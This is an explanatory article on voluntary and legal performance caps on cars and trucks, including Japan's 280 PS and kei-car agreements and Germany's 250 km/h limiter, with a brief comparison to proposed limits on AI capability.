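# Voluntary and Mandated Limits on Car and Truck Performance, and What They Suggest for Limits on AI Capability

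## What is a performance cap, and why is it hard to keep under competition?

A performance cap is a deliberate limit that keeps a product's performance below what its maker could deliver. Carmakers and governments have several times capped the performance of cars and trucks, usually to improve safety, save fuel or avert a stricter law. Some caps have lasted for decades, while others ended as soon as one large firm abandoned them. Proposals to limit the capability of AI systems face the same difficulty, because a developer that holds back may face rivals that don't.

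### Kinds of cap

A power cap limits what the engine may produce. Under the best-known example, Japanese carmakers agreed to sell no car with a stated output above 280 PS. PS is the metric horsepower used in Japan and Germany, equal to about 735.5 watts, so 280 PS is 206 kilowatts, or 276 of the slightly larger imperial horsepower. (English-language press material often prints "hp" for either unit, which causes a good deal of confusion over small differences.)

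A top-speed cap leaves the engine's power alone but stops the vehicle from accelerating beyond a set speed, such as the 250 km/h to which German makers limit many of their fast saloons. The device or software setting that enforces the cap is called a speed limiter. A cap can also vary with the local speed limit. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which the EU requires in new cars, detects that limit and warns the driver or reduces power when the vehicle exceeds it. A recital in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/24/EEC* (1992), a law on truck and bus limiters, already recommended research into limiters that would adjust to road and traffic conditions.

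Caps also differ in who sets them. A single maker may adopt one for its own reasons, as makers of electric cars often do because high speed drains the battery. Rivals may also agree on one, typically without an enforceable contract, and often to make a stricter law less likely. After Suzuki's Hayabusa motorcycle passed 310 km/h in 1999, Japanese and European manufacturers feared a European ban and agreed among themselves on a limit of 300 km/h by the end of that year.

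European law usually imposes a mandated cap through type approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines this as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the administrative and technical rules. The maker then certifies that each vehicle it builds conforms to the approved type. The European Commission's *Technical harmonisation* explains that a vehicle type approved in one EU country can be sold throughout the EU without further tests.

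Type-approval rules bind the manufacturer, who cannot sell a type of vehicle that fails them, while other rules bind the operator. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992) allows heavy trucks on the road only if a limiter holds them to 90 km/h. It applied to trucks registered as far back as 1988, so hauliers had to make sure the trucks they already owned complied. Some limiters instead let the driver choose the speed. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Draft Supplement 1 to Regulation No. 89* (2002) requires that the driver be able to switch such a limiter off at any time and to exceed the set speed by a deliberate action, such as flooring the pedal, after which a warning signal comes on. Because drivers can override it, this kind of limiter mainly helps those who already want to stay within a limit.

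### How a limiter works

On older mopeds, a plate that narrowed the air intake limited speed, and an owner could remove it with a hacksaw in an afternoon. In modern vehicles, most limits are in the engine control unit, the computer that controls fuel, ignition and throttle. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes this unit as a closed loop. It repeatedly reads its sensors, including those for road speed and accelerator pedal position, computes a response, and sets the valves and fuel injectors accordingly.

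With an electronic throttle, the pedal alone no longer determines how far the throttle opens. The electronics magazine Silicon Chip described one system in which the computer treats the pedal position only as the driver's request for torque (the engine's turning force) and weighs it against other requests, including one from the speed limiter.

A Mercedes workshop text, reposted online as Operation CHARM's *GF07.61-P-3019MOR ME-SFI Limiting Maximum Vehicle Speed, Function*, describes how a car's speed is limited to 250 km/h. The control unit for the brakes and stability system sends the road speed to the engine control unit over the car's internal data network. At 250 km/h, the engine control unit reduces the throttle opening and makes the injectors spray fuel for less time. Torque falls and the car stops accelerating.

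A limiter could also cut off the fuel completely, but the engine would stumble each time the supply stopped and restarted. Regulators want smoother control. Under UNECE's test for driver-set limiters, the car's speed must settle within ten seconds of first reaching the limited speed, then stay within 3 km/h of the speed the driver chose. Truck limiters in Europe mainly control the fuel supply, and the 1992 technical rules did not let them apply the ordinary brakes. Such a limiter reduces engine power but can't stop a loaded truck from gaining speed down a long hill.

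Setting a limit in software costs very little because the maker changes only a number, not the parts. Contag and colleagues studied diesel control units built by the supplier Bosch and found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code. The carmakers adapted each unit to a particular model by changing stored constants. A speed limit can also be a stored value. *Limitation of vehicle speed, 3x*, a workshop text from Saab WIS Online, describes an engine computer that limits torque once the car passes a programmed speed, which is 220 km/h for two engine variants.

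Anyone with access can change the number back about as easily, and BMW charges customers for this. In *BMW M Driver's Package now available in South Africa*, the company's South African press officer, Makwana, announced an option that raised the top speed of the M3 and M4 from 250 to 280 km/h for 25,000 rand, and that of the M5 and M6 to 305 km/h for 35,000 rand. Dealers could apply it to cars that customers already owned.

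Volkswagen does the same with power. T3's *VW is charging a subscription to give this EV extra power* (2025) reports that owners of the electric ID.3 can pay £16.50 a month, or £649 once, to raise the motor's output from 150 to 170 kW, and mentions one owner who bought the upgrade from the dashboard menu. With both upgrades, the buyer pays to unlock performance the car can already deliver.

People can also access a car's control unit without the maker's permission. The documents that explain what each of its functions and constants does are not generally public, but many reach tuners, enthusiasts who modify their cars' software for more performance. Contag and colleagues obtained all of their documents from tuners' websites.

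European lawmakers anticipated tampering with truck speed limiters. The Council of the European Communities wrote in the recitals to its 90 km/h rule that limiters serve "no purpose" unless they are technically good enough to guarantee against fraud. Council Directive 92/24/EEC, which set the technical requirements, ruled out any limit that someone could raise or remove on a vehicle in use, even temporarily. Makers had to analyse the effects of failure or tampering, and to allow for seals or special tools that protect the device and its connections. A 2009 regulation repealed the directive, but its clauses show how much extra law it takes to keep a stored speed limit from being changed. No such law covers a voluntary 250 km/h limit, and BMW is free to sell its removal.

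A cap in the hardware is harder to undo than one in software. Japanese law defines kei cars, a class of very small cars with tax and other advantages, by their size and engine displacement. A tuner may get more power out of a kei car's engine, but reprogramming cannot increase its displacement.

### Why a power cap is not a speed cap

At high speed most of an engine's work goes into pushing air aside. The force of air resistance rises with the square of speed, and power is force multiplied by speed, so the power needed rises with the cube:

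P = ½ · ρ · C · A · v³

Here ρ is the density of the air, C the drag coefficient (a measure of how cleanly the shape passes through air), A the frontal area of the car and v its speed. A car that needs 280 PS to reach 250 km/h needs about 484 PS to reach 300 km/h, which is 73 per cent more power for 20 per cent more speed (1.2³ = 1.728). Doubling the power of the same car raises its top speed by only about 26 per cent.

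The estimate leaves out the power absorbed by the tyres and drivetrain, which grows more slowly than the cube of speed. If a tenth of the 280 PS goes into losses that rise only in proportion to speed, the figure for 300 km/h falls to about 469 PS. The estimate also leaves out the effects of a bigger engine, which usually brings more weight, wider tyres and larger openings for cooling air, all of which add resistance and raise the figure. The gearing must also let the engine reach peak power at that speed, and in many cars top gear doesn't allow this. None of these omissions changes the general result.

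A power cap roughly limits top speed, but the limit differs for every car. A maker that cuts air resistance by 10 per cent can raise top speed from 250 to about 259 km/h with the same 280 PS. Trucks are the extreme case. The Council of the European Communities justified speed limiters partly on the ground that the power a truck needs to climb hills also lets it drive on flat roads at speeds unsuited to its brakes and tyres. A power cap low enough to prevent that would make the truck very slow on every climb.

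A speed cap does little to limit a car's power. BMW Group's *New BMW XM options maximum exclusivity and breathtaking performance* lists a large hybrid with 550 kW (748 PS) and a top speed of 250 km/h, or 290 km/h with the optional package. If the car can reach 290 km/h on its full output, the cube rule implies that it needs no more than about 479 PS at 250 km/h. More than a third of its power is then surplus at the capped speed. The driver can still use full power to accelerate at lower speeds, and the car goes from 0 to 100 km/h in 3.8 seconds. Makers who agree to stop competing on top speed can therefore still compete on acceleration, and a 250 km/h limiter would not help a regulator worried about acceleration in towns.

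### The competitive problem

Suppose two carmakers sell fast saloons and both limit them to 250 km/h. They avoid paying for the tyres, brakes and wind-tunnel testing that a faster car would require, and they avoid press coverage that would prompt the transport ministry to intervene. Neither loses sales to the other, because a buyer who wants 280 km/h can't get it from either. Both firms may prefer this to competing on top speed.

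Yet each maker would do better still as the only one to offer 280, because it would take buyers who care about performance from the firm that kept its word. A maker that expects its rival to break the cap also has a strong reason to break it first. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, although rivals that compete year after year can punish a breach in ways that aren't possible in a single round.

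The temptation to break a cap depends on what buyers want. Few owners ever drive at 250 km/h, and a high top speed probably sells cars mainly because it beats that of rival models. If so, a cap costs makers very little as long as they all keep it, but a maker that exceeds it slightly can profit a lot. Some caps don't create this temptation. A haulier that sets its trucks' limiters below the legal maximum to save fuel gets the saving whatever its competitors do.

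A cap is even harder to keep when an outsider, a firm the cap does not bind, sells in the same market. The outsider might be an importer, a new entrant or a small sports-car maker that never joined the agreement. Members can lose customers to it even if they all follow the cap.

A maker can also breach a cap without its rivals noticing. Declared output is the power a maker states for an engine, and delivered output is the power the engine produces when measured. Where an agreement covers only declared output, a maker can advertise the agreed figure and sell a more powerful car, and its rivals will find out only if they test the car on a dynamometer, a test bench with rollers under the wheels. Official papers do not always settle the question. The basic ID.3 appears in Volkswagen's online configurator with 201 imperial horsepower (150 kW), while Auto Express' *Forget Netflix, Volkswagen locks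 horsepower behind paid subscription* reports that the company registers the same car at 228. Top speed is easier to check, since a rival needs only the car, a satellite receiver and an empty stretch of autobahn.

A legal mandate deals with much of this. Importers need type approval just as domestic makers do, so the mandate covers every seller within the territory. Regulators still have to enforce it after they approve a vehicle. The German carmakers' association VDA notes that approval used to depend mainly on prototype tests, and that EU member states must now also carry out regular spot checks on vehicles already approved.

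Under a mandate, there is still a gain from being faster than everyone else, but it passes down to the operators. On a 500-kilometre motorway run, a truck at 100 km/h arrives about 33 minutes ahead of one at 90, and a haulier who tampers with the limiter can charge a customer for the faster delivery.

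## Why did Japan's 280-horsepower limit end in 2004 while its limit for very small cars survived?

Japanese carmakers have agreed on several caps that no law requires. They adopted a 180 km/h speed limiter in the 1970s, a 280 PS ceiling for the most powerful cars in about 1989, and a separate 64 PS ceiling for very small cars, known as kei cars. Only the 280 PS ceiling has ended. The cars it covered competed with uncapped imports in Japan, and their makers sold them with more power abroad. Kei cars have few foreign rivals, and their makers could lose valuable tax advantages if the cars stopped looking modest.

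### The speed limiter of the 1970s

The Japan Times traces the industry's habit of *jishu-kisei*, or "mutual self-restraint", to the mid-1970s, when the police and the government were worried about *bosozoku*, street gangs who sped, disrupted traffic and ignored road laws on motorcycles and in cars. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) proposed that its members mark speedometers no higher than 180 km/h and fit a device that cut the engine's fuel supply at that speed. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, which draws on the Japan Times, adds that the makers went ahead once the public had shown support. The gangs became less active but did not disappear.

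The limiter probably had little to do with that. The highest legal speed in Japan was 100 km/h, and a gang riding through city traffic did not need to reach 180 km/h. But the limiter cost the makers almost nothing in their home market, and it let them show the police that they were taking action.

From November 1974, the law also required a chime that rang when an ordinary car passed about 105 km/h, or a kei car 85 km/h. This rule covered every car sold in Japan, including imports, and the United States and other producers attacked it as a trade barrier. The government withdrew it in 1986. The 180 km/h limiter remained in use after that. It bound only Japanese makers, so foreign firms had no reason to complain about it.

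### The agreement on 280 PS

Road deaths prompted the next cap. They had fallen from a peak of 16,765 in 1970, according to Engineering Community's newsletter *15 Years at 276 HP*. They rose again in the boom of the late 1980s and passed 10,000 in 1988. JAMA asked its members to limit engines to about 280 PS because, according to the News Wheel, it believed that high speeds and road deaths were directly linked. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* gives another motive, the fear of a horsepower race among upcoming sports cars.

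Engineering Community also reports that the makers faced political pressure and the prospect of stricter regulation. If so, the agreement was pre-emption, meaning voluntary restraint that makes a stricter law less likely.

The government's role is less clear. None of these accounts includes a ministry order, and Car Throttle points out that a maker could have exceeded the limit at any time. Officials may still have influenced the decision. In *Gentleman's Agreement removed*, an unsourced post on a forum for Lexus owners, GlobeCLK (2004) wrote that the limit ended partly because the transport ministry had come to think that lifting it would help the economy.

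The same ministry, MLIT, can write a power cap into law. Under MLIT's *道路運送車両の保安基準* (2025), the safety standards for road vehicles, a two-wheeled moped with an engine over 50 cc must have a device that automatically and continuously limits output to 4.0 kW. The detailed rules, in MLIT's *道路運送車両の保安基準の細目を定める告示* (2025), exclude devices whose settings are easy to change or cancel. The 280 PS agreement had neither requirement.

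The 280-horsepower limit came from a Nissan car. Nissan launched the fourth-generation Fairlady Z, sold abroad as the 300ZX, in July 1989, and its turbocharged three-litre engine produced 280 PS (Nissan, *Fairlady Z 300ZX*, 2011). According to GlobeCLK, this was then the most powerful Japanese car, and the makers simply set the limit at its output. A limit at the level of the most powerful existing car is easy to agree on because no maker has to withdraw or weaken a model.

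JAMA's ceiling may instead have come before the Z. All Andorra's *Nissan 300 ZX (Z32). Red version with tuning* describes the Z as the first car sold after JAMA had imposed the ceiling, and rates the twin-turbo version at 304 PS. That figure matches the car's export rating, which suggests that Nissan had a stronger engine available and chose 280 PS for Japan. Nissan and JAMA may also have agreed on 280 PS before the launch.

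Sources disagree about when the limit began. Car Throttle gives 1989. GlobeCLK gives 1990, as does *JDM 280horsepower gentlemans agreement came to the end* (go go go, 2004), a forum post that summarises a report in the newspaper Sankei. The earlier year fits better because the Fairlady Z was already on sale at 280 PS in the summer of 1989. An informal understanding may have no exact start date, and 1990 could be when the other makers' fast models arrived and the limit began to matter.

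The new ceiling could do very little about top speed because the speed limiter already held cars to 180 km/h, so it was an odd remedy if JAMA's concern was high speed. By the cube rule, a car that needs 280 PS to reach 250 km/h needs only about 105 PS to reach 180 km/h. The other 175 PS could help only with acceleration, hills, or driving faster than 180 km/h after the owner had disabled the limiter.

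### Declared and delivered output

The agreement covered a car's official horsepower figure, and Car Throttle calls the gap between that figure and the real one a poorly kept secret. The evidence for the gap is a mix of export ratings, the cars' reputation, and enthusiasts' tests, such as the dynamometer results collected in a trade blog post, RB Motoring's *Does the stock R32 GTR really only make 276 horsepower?*.

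| Car | Declared in Japan | Higher figure | Basis of the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Fairlady Z (300ZX) twin turbo | 280 PS | 304 PS | Export rating, from All Andorra |
| Mitsubishi GTO (3000GT VR-4) | 280 PS | 324 PS | US rating, from Car Throttle |
| Nissan Skyline GT-R (R32) | 280 PS | about 324 PS | Estimate from tests at the wheels, by RB Motoring |
| Toyota Supra RZ (A80) | 280 PS | about 304 PS | Reputation, with no test described, from Car Throttle |

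RB Motoring estimates that the Skyline's engine made about 320 imperial horsepower at the crankshaft, where makers state power. A dynamometer measures power at the wheels, after the gearbox and shafts have absorbed some, which RB Motoring puts at 10 to 15 per cent. An engine that made 276 imperial horsepower (280 PS) would therefore show 235 to 248 at the wheels. Unmodified cars showed about 280, which implies 311 to 329 at the crankshaft.

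The loss is an assumption, though, and dynamometer readings vary. The cars were second-hand, and a previous owner could have raised the output of a supposedly standard car without leaving much trace. These factors could explain part of the 13 to 19 per cent excess, but probably not all of it.

Export ratings are better documented but harder to interpret. Nissan rated the Japanese Fairlady Z at 388 newton-metres of torque at 3,600 rpm and the export version at 384 at the same engine speed. At 6,400 rpm, where both versions reached peak power, Nissan rated the export version 24 PS higher. The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether Nissan held the Japanese engine back near the top of its rev range or understated its power.

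Car Throttle makes a similar argument about the Mitsubishi. It reports that the GTO and its American twin had no mechanical differences. If they also had the same engine settings, the Japanese power rating was about 14 per cent too low. Car Throttle calls their identical official torque, 308 pound-feet, the "dead giveaway", but this is weaker evidence. A turbocharged engine reaches peak torque well below the speed at which it reaches peak power, so Mitsubishi could have lowered peak power by cutting the boost at high revs without changing the peak torque.

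Some of the restraint was real but easy to undo. Engineering Community describes a small brass restrictor in a hose on the Skyline GT-R. It controlled the pressure signal to the wastegates, valves that limit boost by diverting exhaust gas past the turbochargers. The restrictor kept boost at about 0.7 to 0.8 bar above atmospheric pressure. Owners who removed it often saw 0.9 to 1.0 bar without changing the engine computer.

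Moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second raises the absolute pressure in the intake from 1.75 to 1.95 bar. That provides about 11 per cent more air and, if the fuel supply keeps up, very roughly 11 per cent more power. An engine that actually made 280 PS would then make about 310. Engineering Community warns that doing this without retuning the fuel and ignition risks damaging the engine.

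The makers also allowed exceptions. According to Car Throttle, the agreement exempted their in-house tuning divisions, and Nissan's Nismo sold a Skyline with 400 PS. The post by go go go lists three limited-edition Subarus over the limit, with 293, 300 and 320 horsepower.

All this made the agreement easier to keep. A maker could not advertise more than 280 PS, but that hurt little while its domestic rivals advertised the same number, and it could still sell a faster car to buyers who read the magazines. No maker had much reason to expose another. But because the agreement limited advertised power more than actual power, it couldn't do much for road safety, its original purpose.

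### What the makers competed on instead

A limit on peak power still lets carmakers raise power at engine speeds where it is below the limit. Power is torque multiplied by rotational speed, so the Fairlady Z's 388 newton-metres at 3,600 rpm amounted to about 199 PS. Nissan could have added 80 PS at that engine speed without changing the advertised peak, and drivers would have felt the difference when overtaking.

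Nissan did something similar with the Skyline. Engineering Community lists the R32 model's torque as 353 newton-metres and the later R34's as 392, an 11 per cent increase, with power unchanged at 280 PS. It also cites a 1999 interview, passed on by a reader, in which a Nissan engineer said the team had raised torque across the rev range while keeping peak power at the agreed figure.

Racing also encouraged makers to build strong engines. To enter a car in the touring-car class known as Group A, or in the World Rally Championship, a maker had to sell a road car with the same basic engine. Engineering Community argues that this is why Japanese road cars of the 1990s had engines much stronger than 280 PS required. Mitsubishi's Lancer Evolution, for example, had a thick cast-iron engine block that could withstand far higher boost than the standard car used. The makers met the limit by restricting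 the engine's airflow and left the expensive parts unchanged. Owners could then pay a tuner to add the missing power.

Sources disagree on whether the cap also improved handling. A reader who replied to go go go thought it had pushed engineers towards better road-holding and four-wheel drive, and several of the best-known 280 PS cars, including the Skyline GT-R, the Lancer Evolution and the Subaru Impreza, did have four-wheel drive. But rallying is enough to explain four-wheel drive in the last two. The Sankei report, as go go go summarised it, contained the opposite complaint, that development of the chassis, brakes and suspension had suffered because engineers designed the whole car around 280 PS. Both could be true if makers worked hard on handling but only for the power they were allowed to declare.

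### Why the agreement ended

According to go go go, Sankei had reported by mid-June 2004 that the industry would end its voluntary limit. The News Wheel places the announcement in July, when JAMA's chairman, Itaru Koeda, spoke to the press. Engineering Community dates the end to October, when Honda put a 300 PS car on sale. These dates could all be correct if they mark the decision, the public statement and the first car to exceed the old limit. No published text of the decision gives the month.

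JAMA said little about the power limit in its general statements. JAMA (2004), its business plan for the year, was published on 20 May, a few weeks before the Sankei report, and did not mention the limit. The following January, Koeda (2005), in *New Year's Message*, named road safety as a top priority but did not mention the limit either.

Falling road deaths made the 280-horsepower limit easier to abandon, but they don't explain why it ended in 2004, because deaths had been falling for more than a decade by then. By the National Police Agency's count, which covers people who die within 24 hours of a crash, deaths kept rising after the agreement began, to about 11,450 in 1992, then fell to about 7,400 in 2004. The News Wheel connects the fall with airbags, better seat belts and anti-lock brakes, and notes that it made some people doubt whether horsepower had ever mattered.

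According to a second-hand account in the News Wheel, Koeda's own reason was that JAMA had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. This is hard to accept literally, because the energy of a crash rises with the square of speed and JAMA's members kept fitting the 180 km/h limiter. Koeda may have meant that powerful cars had not proved more deadly.

Even that finding would have been hard to establish. Cars at the limit were a small share of traffic, many of them made more power than their manufacturers declared, and there was no comparable case without the agreement. At most, JAMA could have said that it found no sign the cap had saved lives.

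Commercial pressure fits the timing better. JAMA could speak for every domestic producer, but it had no control over importers. Its *塗装小委員会報告資料* (2004), a presentation on emissions from paint shops, lists 14 member companies and 100 per cent coverage. According to go go go's summary, Porsches and the AMG versions of Mercedes cars had made 400 horsepower unremarkable on Japanese roads. Uncapped imports had been on sale throughout the agreement, so their presence alone can't have ended it, but the gap in power between them and domestic cars had grown.

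The makers were also competing against their own export models. The same summary names the Lexus LS and the Infiniti Q45 as Japanese cars sold abroad with more than 280 horsepower, and reports that the industry had come to see two standards for the same car as inefficient. In its May 2004 plan, JAMA described cars as "full-fledged international commodities" and called for common technical rules and harmonised certification around the world, which a power limit that existed only in Japan did not fit.

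GlobeCLK's post helps to explain why the agreement lasted as long as it did. In this account the makers meant it to run for three years. Then the economy weakened, and they kept it because it spared them the cost of a power race. Buyers meanwhile turned to minivans, sport utility vehicles and kei cars, few of which came near 280 PS, so hardly anyone pressed for a change. The exception was the luxury class, where a Japanese saloon with 280 PS stood next to German cars with twelve cylinders. The post gives no sources, but the cars that followed bear it out. (An agreement that rivals keep in order to save money may also interest a competition authority.)

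### The Honda Legend and what followed

Honda introduced the new Legend, a large saloon with a 300 PS 3.5-litre V6, on 7 October 2004 (Honda, 2004). It was priced at 5.25 million yen with tax, and Honda planned to sell 500 a month in Japan. Koeda put the whole Japanese market that year at 5.83 million vehicles, so at that rate the first car to exceed the limit officially would account for about one sale in a thousand. Much of Honda's announcement described a four-wheel-drive system that could vary the torque sent to each rear wheel, the kind of feature on which the agreement had encouraged carmakers to compete.

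JAMA gave up the limit before the Honda Legend went on sale, and posts in June and August had already named the Legend as the first car that would exceed 280 PS. These dates suggest a more orderly end than the one enthusiasts often describe, in which Honda broke the agreement. But an engine takes years to develop, so Honda must have planned for 300 PS well before June, and the other members may have agreed to end the limit because they knew that one of them was about to pass it. Car Throttle thinks they had long understood that once one maker broke the limit on paper, the rest would follow.

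Honda suffered no visible penalty. In November Honda (2004) announced that the Legend had won Japan's Car of the Year award. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Since the "Gentlemen's agreement" has expired*, luxury saloons from Lexus and Nissan came next, and the sports models came later. In 2007 Nissan launched a new GT-R with 480 PS, by Car Throttle's figures, and the 2016 version had about 550 horsepower. Top Gear's *the Toyota GR GT's 641bhp is just the right amount of power* (2026) discusses a new Toyota with about 650 PS, more than twice the old limit.

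### Why the 180 km/h limiter stayed

The makers kept their older cap on top speed when they dropped the horsepower limit in 2004. In 2026 ordinary Japanese cars sold in Japan still stop accelerating at about 180 km/h, although no law requires it. Nissan fitted the limiter even to the Japanese version of the 2007 GT-R, which had much more than 280 horsepower, but let the driver switch it off when the car's satellite navigation showed it was at an approved racing circuit.

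The 180 km/h limiter has survived competition from the same uncapped imports that the 280 PS agreement faced, so such competition can't be enough to end a cap. The imports must also offer something customers want. Drivers can feel the difference between 280 and 400 PS at a legal speed on any slip road, but they can't legally use the difference between 180 and 250 km/h in a country whose fastest motorways now allow 120. Importers can still boast about top speed, but doing so wins them fewer sales than it would in Germany, where drivers can test it on the autobahn.

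The speed cap also costs exporters little, because they can build one engine for all markets and set a different top speed in its control unit for Japan. Under the 280 PS agreement, a maker that complied honestly had to restrict or retune the engine itself for Japan, and then explain to Japanese buyers why foreign buyers got a more powerful car.

### The 64 PS limit on kei cars

The kei limit began much as the 280 PS limit did. In 1987 Suzuki's Alto Works, a turbocharged hatchback, reached 64 PS, and carmakers treated that as the ceiling from then on. The 64 PS limit has never been part of the legal definition of a kei car, which allows a length of up to 3.4 metres, a width of up to 1.48 metres, a height of up to 2 metres and an engine of up to 660 cc.

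An imported sports car shows the difference between the law and the agreement. The British maker Caterham builds a version of its two-seat Seven, the Seven 170, with Suzuki's 660 cc turbocharged engine. The car is small enough to count as a kei car in Japan, and its engine makes about 85 PS, while Suzuki's own kei cars use engines of the same family at 64 PS. The displacement rule does restrain power, since an engine of that size can't produce 200 PS and remain cheap and durable, but it allows at least a third more power than the makers use.

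The Caterham has not started a power race, probably because it takes no customers from the practical kei cars that most buyers choose. Kei cars account for more than a third of new cars sold in Japan, and most are tall family cars. Mizuho Bank (2026) describes them as everyday transport, especially in the provinces, and says their owners value low taxes and easy handling on narrow streets. These buyers have little reason to pay for an extra 20 PS, and people who want an open sports car would not buy a tall family car instead.

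Few other outsiders have entered the class. Mizuho Bank notes that the kei standard is unique to Japan, so a foreign firm has to design a car for a single country and then compete with specialists. This protects the 64 PS limit. The 280 PS limit had no such protection, because Porsche and Mercedes could sell in Japan the same cars that they sold everywhere else.

The kei makers also share a tax advantage that they could lose. The owner of a kei car pays 10,800 yen a year in vehicle tax, compared with 25,000 yen for the smallest ordinary car. The Japan Light Motor Vehicle and Motorcycle Association, a dealers' body, told a government panel on car taxes in *『自動車関係税制のあり方に関する検討会』ヒアリング 説明資料* (2025) that the government had already raised the tax sharply for new kei cars from 2015. The association opposed any further increase, and also a proposal to tax kei cars by weight.

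Its argument rested on the kei car being the minimum necessary four-wheeled vehicle, which would be harder to claim of a kei car with 100 PS. No maker has published this as its reason for staying at 64 PS, but the incentive is clear. A firm that broke the limit would gain a few enthusiastic customers and might give the finance ministry an argument for taxing every kei car like an ordinary one. The 280 PS agreement protected no such privilege, so once the threat of stricter regulation had faded, makers of large saloons had no comparable reason to keep to the limit.

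The limit still held in the mid-2020s, even as electric motors began to replace engines. Nissan's electric Sakura of 2022 has a 47 kW (64 PS) motor, and Honda chose the same figure for its N-ONE e: in September 2025. The 660 cc rule doesn't restrict electric motors, which have no displacement, and the law sets no limit on power, but both makers have kept to the agreed 64 PS.

They have also increased torque, which a peak-power limit does not restrict. The Sakura's motor produces 195 newton-metres, against about 100 for a turbocharged petrol kei car. It therefore reaches its full 47 kW at only 2,300 rpm and can hold it over most of its speed range. A petrol engine with 100 newton-metres produces about 24 kW at the same speed and reaches 47 kW only near the top of its range. The two cars have the same declared output, but the electric one has full power available much more of the time. Nissan's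 engineers had raised the Skyline's torque by 11 per cent under an unchanged limit, while the Sakura has nearly double the torque of a petrol kei car.

Electric motors also remove a cost that helped to end the 280 PS agreement. Mizuho Bank observes that a maker of petrol cars has to design a separate engine for each displacement class. With electric cars, it could build one powertrain with spare power, then use software alone to set a lower output for kei cars and a higher one for small cars sold abroad. Meeting two standards with the same hardware would cost almost nothing. The limit would also be easier to break, because the extra power would already be in the car.

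Foreign competition in kei cars is also growing. *BYD対抗、戦略の裏側 「EVに絞る」か「HEVを生かす」か* (富岡, 2026) describes how Japanese makers are preparing their electric and hybrid kei cars to compete with the Chinese carmaker BYD, which showed an electric kei car in Tokyo in October 2025. BYD is not part of the Japanese makers' old understanding and could offer more than 64 PS without breaking any law.

Japanese makers have so far not responded by adding power. Daihatsu, one of the largest kei makers, has accepted weaker performance at high speed in its new hybrid system to keep the mechanism small enough for a kei car. If buyers continue to care more about price, space and range than about power, BYD will gain little from a more powerful motor.

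## Why did German carmakers stop at 250 km/h, and can one maker hold a limit alone?

German carmakers have never formally dropped their 250 km/h limit, whereas Japan's 280 PS agreement came to a definite end. BMW introduced the German limit on a twelve-cylinder saloon in 1987, most probably to weaken the case for a general speed limit on the autobahn, and Mercedes-Benz and Audi followed. By 2005 all three were making or planning exceptions, and they now charge for a higher limit. Volvo, Renault and Dacia have since adopted a limit of 180 km/h without waiting for their rivals. The lower limit seems to have done them little harm, because few of their customers want to drive faster.

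### Where the limit came from

Popular accounts usually date the limit to the 1970s. The Truth About Cars' *German Speed Limits* (2006) describes a "gentleman's agreement" from that decade, when the Green Party wanted speed limits on the autobahn, and Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* gives the same origin. The trade press gives a later date. According to European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, which reprinted a report from Automotive News Europe, BMW began the limit in 1987 with its new 750i, to defuse efforts by German politicians to impose a speed limit. (Just Auto carried the same report, so the two do not count as separate evidence.)

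The 1970s version doesn't fit the history of the Greens, who became a national party only in January 1980 and entered the federal parliament in 1983. Local green lists ran in elections before then, but they had no say in national traffic law.

It doesn't fit BMW's cars either, because if there was an agreement in the 1970s, BMW was openly breaking it. BMW Group's *25 Jahre BMW M1* (2003) gives the M1, a sports car of 1978, a top speed well over 260 km/h, and a German magazine measured 264.7 km/h in 1979. BMW built only 445 M1s, so the car could have been an exception, but the M635 CSi of 1984, a fast version of an ordinary BMW coupé, also reached 255 km/h.

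A third account, Thapar's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter*, probably moves a dispute from 2006 back by about thirty years, which may show how the story grew. Thapar traces the 250 km/h limit to the late 1970s, when the European Union was supposedly trying to cut carbon dioxide from cars. The EU did not yet exist under that name, and European car policy did not yet target carbon dioxide. Thapar also writes that a transport minister who favoured lower emissions rejected a 120 km/h limit, and that unrestricted autobahns made up only about 2 per cent of German roads. The Truth About Cars reported nearly the same exchange as current news in 2006, with the minister Wolfgang Tiefensee rejecting a 120 km/h limit and supporters citing the same 2 per cent.

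Evidence from 1987 supports the trade press. BMW published the 750i's specifications in February and showed the car in Geneva in March, according to Santer's *25 years of BMW 12-cylinder engines*. That September, Motor Sport's *New cars* reported that a limiter cut in at 155 mph and that BMW was "evasive about why". It noted that this was 250 km/h, a politically sensitive figure in Germany, where ecology parties were campaigning against speed.

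The campaign had reached parliament by then. The Bundestag minutes, *Plenarprotokoll 11/21* (1987), record a 26 June debate on speeding. Road deaths had risen to almost 9,000 in 1986, after several years of decline, and the magazine Der Spiegel had just published an alarmed article about racing on German roads. The Greens demanded a limit of 100 km/h on the autobahn, and the Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, supported the European Commission's proposal of 120. Even a minister in the conservative-led government, Rita Süssmuth, had called for a limit the weekend before. The transport minister, Jürgen Warnke, ruled out a limit, but a maker about to sell a very fast saloon still had good reason to avoid attention.

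There is therefore good evidence that BMW began limiting its cars in 1987, and its motive was probably political. There is less evidence of an agreement between carmakers. European Rubber Journal calls the agreement informal and reports that Mercedes, Audi and others "adopted" the limit after BMW, but no text, date or meeting is known. The others may have copied BMW without an agreement, since a rival that sold a faster saloon would have given the Greens an obvious example. Tyres may also have been a factor, as Jalopnik notes that 250 km/h was well within what they could withstand.

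The limit made little difference to BMW's cars at first. Its M5 saloon of 1984 reached 245 km/h with 286 PS and no limiter. By the cube rule, the 750i's 300 PS would have made the M5 only about 4 km/h faster. The 750i had a smoother body and could probably have gone slightly over 250 km/h without its limiter. As with the Nissan that reached 280 PS, the limit was close to what the best existing car could do.

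### How the limit eroded

As engines became more powerful, the limit reduced top speed by a larger amount. BMW's twelve-cylinder 760i, from about 2002, had 445 PS but was still limited to 250 km/h. Classic Driver describes a later version with 544 PS and the same self-imposed limit. If a large saloon needs about 300 PS to reach 250 km/h, the cube rule implies that without a limiter the first car would reach roughly 285 km/h and the second about 305. The limit therefore lowered their top speeds by about 35 and 55 km/h, compared with a few km/h for the earlier 750i.

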